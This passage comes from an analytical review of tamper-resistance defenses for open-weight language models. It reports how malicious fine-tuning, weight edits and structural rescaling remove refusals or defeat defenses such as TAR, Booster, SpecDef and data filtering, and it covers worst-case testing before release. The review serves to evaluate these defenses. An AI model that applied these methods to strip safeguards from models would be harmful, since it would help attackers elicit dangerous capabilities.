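Some of the smallest models scored lower, but they were not much safer. After malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B refused 12% of harmful requests, and the 8-billion-parameter version refused 10%. The smaller model averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the larger one, mainly because its harmful answers were worse. Larger models did not appear harder to attack. In shorter searches, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93.

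Of the five defended models, only two differed much from undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct. One used CRL, a defense that groups the model's representations of harmful requests together so that the model can't answer them in detail. CRL lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it. CRL may therefore help customers who fine-tune for harmless purposes without hindering attackers.

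The other was TAR, which lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Scores from a second automated judge showed a larger benefit, averaging 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 without a defense.

This protection made the model less capable. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Part of the gap arose because the TAR model often wrote out an answer without giving its letter, which the automatic grader counted as wrong. When a language model graded the answers instead, TAR's accuracy rose only to 24%, so most of the loss was real. The drop is much larger than the one Tamirisa and colleagues measured on MMLU, an easier test.

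Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to Llama 3 8B, its Instruct version and Qwen3-8B, mostly with the settings recommended in the original papers. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune changed the average score under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the Instruct and Qwen models. SDD's self-degradation therefore didn't stop the search from finding attacks that left the model both harmful and capable. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Instruct model and had no effect on the other two.

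The remaining two defenses, T-Vaccine (a variant of Vaccine) and CTRL (which rewrites training data), cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 40% to between 7% and 9%. Even so, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.70 or higher. CTRL may not be responsible for all of its accuracy loss, because ordinary training on the same data lowered accuracy just as much.

Earlier research found a similar pattern. A review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, found that designers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defenses withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

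### A weakened attack and a full one

This test may be unfair to defenses built for milder attacks, such as Booster, which was designed for fine-tuning services. Hossain and colleagues therefore compared two versions of harmful LoRA training, a weakened one with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and a full one with up to 1,024 steps on purely harmful data.

At 16 examples per step, the weakened attack trains the model on about 20 harmful examples (64 steps × 16 examples × 2% harmful). The longest full attack trains it on about 16,000, including repeats, or 800 times as many.

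The team also gave the defender a chance to tune the defense, in three stages:

1. Search for the strongest weakened attack on the undefended model.
2. Search for the defense settings that best resist that attack.
3. Search again for the best weakened attack and the best full attack on the newly defended model.

The third stage matters because an attacker who meets a tuned defense can retune the attack as well.

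Under the weakened attack, tuned Booster cut the harmful score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on the Llama 3 8B base model it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered the score on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full attack, every configuration of both defenses ended at 0.82 or above on all three models. Undefended Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 0.81 and 0.83 under harmful LoRA training, so the defenses gave no visible protection.

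On Qwen3-8B, Booster nearly eliminates harmful fine-tuning under the weakened attack but does nothing against the full attack. A paper that tested only one of these attacks could report either result and be correct about that attacker. The result for the weakened attack is useful to a provider who can cap the number of steps and filter out most harmful examples. It doesn't reassure a developer who is about to publish the weights, because nothing in the weights enforces the cap.

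A defense can also fail when the attack stays within its assumptions. With tuned Booster, the Llama base model's score was almost six times as high as Qwen3-8B's under the same limits on steps and data. Booster also lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's MMLU-Pro accuracy, by 14 points with default settings and by 8 after tuning. A provider would therefore have to test and tune the defense on each model it serves, across the full range of settings its customers can choose.

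An attacker who holds the weights can also attack a model without training it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) restored harmful answers in models protected by TAR and SEAM by editing the weights directly.

### Testing the worst case before release

If a developer can't prevent people from removing a model's safeguards, it can at least find out how dangerous the model would be without them. The developer privately fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, measures what the model can then do, and uses the result to decide whether to publish the weights.

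Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker who controls the training could do with a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialized data, and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. Such an attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Rosati and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues set the same upper limit, but OpenAI tested close to it, whereas most tests of defenses stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

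The team first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. *Bait* later showed, with an attack that cost $20, that this step takes far less than the full budget.

The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on specialized tasks and let the model search the web. On one test, which asks for long written answers about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the maliciously trained version beat the human experts. This training was necessary because testing only the release version would have shown that it refuses without measuring its knowledge of the subject.

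The trained model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. It did slightly better than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were not public, on one of four internal biology tests and worse on the other three. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models were about equal on average. The version trained for cybersecurity did worse than o3.

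The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model crosses that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues also compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with existing open-weight models. It was generally the most capable in biology, scoring about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 on the SecureBio tests. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available to attackers. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

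The competing open models had not gone through malicious fine-tuning, so the study probably underestimated their worst cases. That would make the added risk from gpt-oss smaller than it appeared. But the study could only measure what OpenAI's methods achieved at the time. An attacker with better methods could later elicit more harmful capability from the same weights, which OpenAI can't withdraw.

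The study also checked whether filtering the pretraining data had helped. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology text and roughly halved several other biology datasets. After refusal removal, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which used a stricter filter, but it suggests that a developer should measure what its own filter achieves before counting it as a safeguard.

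Such testing was unusual when OpenAI did it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers were comprehensively testing for dangerous abilities after removing safeguards. Meta, for example, generally didn't publish numerical estimates of such abilities for its Llama models. That toolkit and TamperBench offer free software for attacking a model and measuring the result, so a smaller developer can run part of such a test without building its own tools. But TamperBench's main score measures how fully a model answers harmful requests. To estimate how much those answers would help an attacker, a developer also needs tests of specialized skill like the ones OpenAI used, and people who can judge the results.

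## Whether resistance to a free choice of optimizer can be guaranteed

A test like OpenAI's shows what certain attacks achieved, but it can't rule out that an attack with another learning rate or optimizer would have achieved more. To rule that out, a developer would need a proof that every attack within some budget fails. In two 2026 papers, Domenic Rosati, who also led the work on RepNoise, and his coauthors studied two possible bases for such a proof. One paper covers slowing all training by changing the curvature of the loss, and the other covers removing dangerous information from the model. Neither approach supported a guarantee.

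### How curvature limits the learning rate

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same learning-rate limit that condition-number immunization relies on. Gradient descent diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2/*a*, where *a* is the largest curvature of the loss.

Write L for the smoothness constant, which is at least as large as the largest singular value of the Hessian. Standard theory gives a number of steps *k* that is always enough to bring the gradient below ε:

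$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\big(L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert\big)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here θ₀ is the released weights and θ\* is the point where training ends. For Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients, the number of steps needed to bring a convex loss within ε of its minimum grows with √L. If a defender multiplies L by 10,000, the first step count rises by a factor of 100 million and Nesterov's by about 100. Both counts are guaranteed to be enough, so a particular attack may need fewer steps.

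Under the formula, a defender could also slow an attacker in two other ways, but Rosati and colleagues reject both. The defender could move the weights far from θ\*, but pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks. The defender could also trap the model in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in large networks, hard to find, and easy to escape with some random noise. Their reasons for rejecting both come from earlier research and are not part of the proofs.

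### SpecDef: more curvature with the same outputs

Spectral Deformation (SpecDef) raises the curvature without changing what the model computes. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, 3. A defender can replace this weight with two, 3,000 and 0.001, whose product is still 3. With a squared-error loss and an input of 1, the curvature was 1 along the original weight and is 3,000², or 9 million, along the new small weight. The learning rate therefore has to stay below about 0.0000002. Any other weight whose curvature is still 1 would then need more than 20 million steps to cover 99% of the distance to its best value.

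The problem remains with Adam, even though it adjusts each weight's step. Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, and a change of 0.00001 to the small weight now moves the output by 0.03, 3,000 times as much as the same change to the original weight.

In a real network, SpecDef picks a few weight matrices and multiplies their largest singular values, which measure how much a matrix can stretch its input, by a number α. It then inserts an extra layer beside each matrix to cancel the stretching. The supporting theorem says that if part of the Hessian is a product of matrices ABC, and B is a weight matrix, then

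$$\sigma_{\max}(H)\ \ge\ c_1\,c_2\;\sigma_i(A)\,\sigma_{\max}(B)\,\sigma_j(C)$$

Here H is the whole Hessian, σ_max is a matrix's largest singular value, and σᵢ and σⱼ are singular values that the person applying the bound can choose. The cosines c₁ and c₂ measure how well the main directions of neighboring matrices line up. If these directions line up badly, a cosine can be zero and the bound guarantees nothing, so the defender has to tune α and choose the layers by experiment.

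Scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, even with α at one billion. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model took less than 15 seconds. But SpecDef blocks harmless training as well as harmful training, so it fails the trainability condition for immunization.

With α at 10,000, every attempt to restore dangerous biology knowledge to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model broke the model within about 10 steps. With the same α, some runs of ordinary harmful fine-tuning survived at most of the learning rates tested, and the team had to raise α to one million before every run failed. Too small an α can even help the attacker, because it makes the gradients larger without making training unstable.

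The tests also included three optimizers that seem well suited to defeating SpecDef because they estimate curvature and correct for it. None of them got around SpecDef once α was large enough. SpecDef therefore resists a fairly free choice of optimizer, as long as the attacker doesn't change the model's structure.

### One setting and the apparent strength of a defense

The same paper compares earlier defenses under five learning rates. The attacker trained on about 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, and the team counted the steps until accuracy on other questions passed 60%. Training ran for at most 510 steps. Where no run reached the target, the table gives the final accuracy instead.

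| Learning rate, as a multiple of the lowest tested | 1× | 5× | 8× | 10× | 30× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not reached (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| Circuit breaking | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| TAR | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strongest filter | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not reached (47.6%) | 126 |

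If tested only at the lowest rate, TAR would seem to have hardly changed after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it withstood the attack for 66 steps, about three times as long as the undefended model's 20 but far less resistance than the first column suggests. RepNoise's advantage almost disappears at the second rate.

TAR also failed each time well within the 500 steps that Tamirisa and colleagues still claim it resists. However, the TAR model tested came from another group's published collection, so it may differ from the original. The test is also easier for the attacker than training on biology texts would be. The undefended model started at 48.2%, so it had only 12 points to gain, and some of that gain probably came from learning the question format.

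### What it costs to undo SpecDef

An attacker with full weight access can change a model's structure as well as its weights, and Rosati and colleagues prove that this defeats SpecDef. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with *n* layers. By adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers, an informed attacker can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

without changing the model's outputs. The attacked model is then about *k* times as large, which is why the paper describes the cost as linear in model size.

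If M is one million and training works again once the multiplier has fallen to 10, the attacker needs *k* = 6. If the defender squares M to one trillion, the attacker needs *k* = 12. The *k* the attacker needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of M.

The team measured this overhead on a model with 360 million parameters, after applying SpecDef to all its layers, which roughly doubled the model's size. Undoing SpecDef required a model about 4 times larger again when α was 100,000, 6 times larger at one million and 10 times larger at 10 million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. For a very large model, a tenfold increase could put the attack out of reach of someone with a few graphics cards, but not of a state or a large company.

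Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single maliciously fine-tuned copy can spread to many users. A defense that makes harmful fine-tuning harder without preventing it therefore has to deter the best-equipped attacker who is willing to share the result.

### Which defenses the theorem covers

A second theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. It assumes that the training data are bounded, and that the activation functions between layers neither stretch their inputs much nor have large first or second derivatives. Under these conditions, the only way to raise the curvature without limit while preserving the model's outputs is through the weight matrices, and the attacker can reverse changes made there. The proof is for simple feed-forward networks, but the paper extends it to common architectures, including transformers,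 under further technical assumptions.

The main text then claims that any method that slows harmful training as much as possible is vulnerable to this attack. But the theorems cover only methods that preserve the model's outputs and work by raising its largest curvature. RepNoise, TAR and most other defenses in this literature do neither. Rosati and colleagues examined the weights of seven earlier defenses and found singular values close to those of an undefended model. An appendix accordingly acknowledges that the theory does not rule out these defenses as a class.

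These defenses seem to work by making the harmful loss nearly flat in the directions the attacker needs, and the experiments suggest that this protection is fragile. After a small change that sharpened the curvature but preserved the outputs, RepNoise failed in 26 steps at a setting where it had previously withstood all 510. One of the curvature-estimating optimizers brought the TAR model past 60% in 86 steps, and another broke it in every run. Someone may still design a flatness-based defense that lasts, but no theorem supports one yet.

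SpecDef can still be useful to a developer who mainly worries about accidents, because a customer who unknowingly trains on damaging data won't enlarge the model to get around a defense. But this customer can't train the model on anything else either.

### Why removing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

The other approach is to make sure that the model contains nothing for the attacker to recover. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, first define what a guarantee would have to promise. For a model with weights θ and a family 𝔄 of permitted attacks, the recovery time is

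$$\tau_{\mathfrak A}(\theta)=\inf_{\mathcal A\in\mathfrak A}\ \min\{t:\ \mathbb E[\mathcal L(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\}$$

Each attack 𝒜 fixes the optimizer, the learning rate and the weights to be trained. The recovery time is the smallest number of updates that any attack in the family needs to bring its expected loss down to ε. In the table above, which uses accuracy instead of loss, the TAR model's recovery time is 66 steps if the family contains all five learning rates, and more than 510 if it contains only the lowest. A guarantee is a lower bound on the recovery time.

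The paper measures information by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help to predict another. A small example shows why this can't determine the recovery time. Take a model with two weights that outputs *abx*, where *x* is either −1 or 1, and suppose the attacker wants it to output *x*. The loss is

$$\tfrac12\,(ab-1)^2$$

One model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and another has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0. Both output zero for every input, so their outputs contain no information about the right answer. For the first model, the gradient with respect to *a* is −1, and one step with a learning rate of 1 gives *a* = 1 and a loss of zero. For the second, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes it. If a guarantee is based only on information, the minimum number of updates it guarantees must be the same for both models, and so can't be more than one.

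The second model is no safer against someone who can edit the weights. If the family of attacks includes setting *b* to 1 by hand, the second model also recovers in one update.

Values of *b* between 0 and 1 produce intermediate speeds. An update changes *a* by an amount proportional to *b*, and the output then changes by *b* times that amount, so the speed depends on *b*². Rosati and colleagues built a version of this example on top of a small language model, with identical outputs at every scale. This version typically relearned to sort news articles in 1 update at full scale and 306 updates at one-fiftieth of the scale, and failed to relearn within 500 updates at smaller scales. An attacker can cancel this slowdown completely by raising the learning rate.

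They saw a similar effect in a small BERT model trained to forget two categories of news. In one run, the model needed 280 updates to relearn them, but only 25 after a change to its weights that left its outputs the same, even though the attacker used the best of three learning rates in both cases.

A model trained on filtered data contains no information about the particular harmful documents that were removed, but the harmless documents may have given it much of what it needs to learn the same subject.

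### The reanalysis of Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data withstood about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology text. Rosati and colleagues asked how much of that resistance came from the missing knowledge and how much from how the weights happened to be scaled. They rescaled some of the weights in the most heavily filtered model and in the unfiltered one, without changing either model's outputs. The rescaling needs one pass over those weights and no data or training.

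They then trained all the weights on 1,173 WMDP biology questions and held back 100 more for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives the median.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
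| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling also made the unfiltered model slower to learn than the filtered one, so a gap in learning speed between two released models is weak evidence that filtering caused the gap.

The paper goes further and calls the original resistance an artifact of scaling, but these results don't establish that. On the held-back questions, which are a better sign of usable knowledge, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one. With only 100 questions and three runs, that difference could be due to chance, but so could some of the improvement from rescaling. The comparison is also uneven because the team sped up the filtered model but only slowed down the unfiltered one. Under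 the paper's own definition, the models should be compared at their fastest learning speeds, and a favorable rescaling might have helped the unfiltered model too.

The attack also used only plain gradient descent on small batches, at one learning rate, for 293 updates, a small fraction of the original attacks' length. Rescaling affects other optimizers differently, so the result may not hold for them. The three runs differed only in the order of the training questions.

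Rosati and colleagues say that filtering can still slow an attack, but they object to treating the absence of information as a guarantee. Casper and O'Brien, who also led the Deep Ignorance work, were already cautious about the practical value of such resistance in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). They and their colleagues write that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they consider it unclear whether the difficulty of finding training data would hold attackers back much.

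A guarantee would have to limit how much progress any permitted attack can make at every point in training. Neither of the two Rosati papers shows how to do this against an attacker who can also rearrange the model.

### Cryptographic and hardware locks

Another option is to prevent the attacker from training the model at all. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggested using cryptography for strong resistance, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also recommend work on encryption and on hardware that can prove what it is running. If the attacker can neither read nor change the weights, their choice of optimizer doesn't matter.

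Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Casper and colleagues describe how a developer could use it to publish an encrypted model while keeping the only means of encrypting inputs for it. Users would have the file but would need the developer's help with every request. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter models used in many experiments on fine-tuning defenses are at least 70 times larger.

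Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which check that they are allowed to run it. Casper and colleagues expect the need for specialized hardware to be a serious barrier, especially for smaller developers, and see at most niche uses for either kind of lock. Some existing processors have trusted execution environments, which isolate part of the memory from other software, but according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), they were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries such as states. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation inside. It would have no general-purpose software and only a minimal interface for running the model and perhaps a few other functions.

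A developer could also keep some of the model's layers on its own servers and publish the rest. This takes less computation than encryption but adds delay, because the two parts must exchange data for every token. In tests on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct the missing part if it was small. Researchers don't yet know how much harder reconstruction becomes for larger models or larger missing parts.

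All of these locks work by removing full access to the weights. Casper and colleagues don't count such releases as open-weight, because users can't run the whole model independently. Users would also lose much of what they want from open weights, including the freedom to adapt the model and study its internals. If the lock's interface allowed fine-tuning, the user would be in the same position as the customer of a fine-tuning service, and the developer would again need defenses such as data moderation.

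A lock also doesn't make the weights themselves any harder to train. Anyone who extracts them from the device, steals the key, or copies them before encryption can fine-tune them freely. Even while the lock works, users can try to jailbreak the model with prompts or train another model on its answers.

Casper and colleagues see locks mainly as a temporary measure before full release, when a developer could watch for misuse and still change its plans. The developer can't restore the lock after publishing the unencrypted weights.
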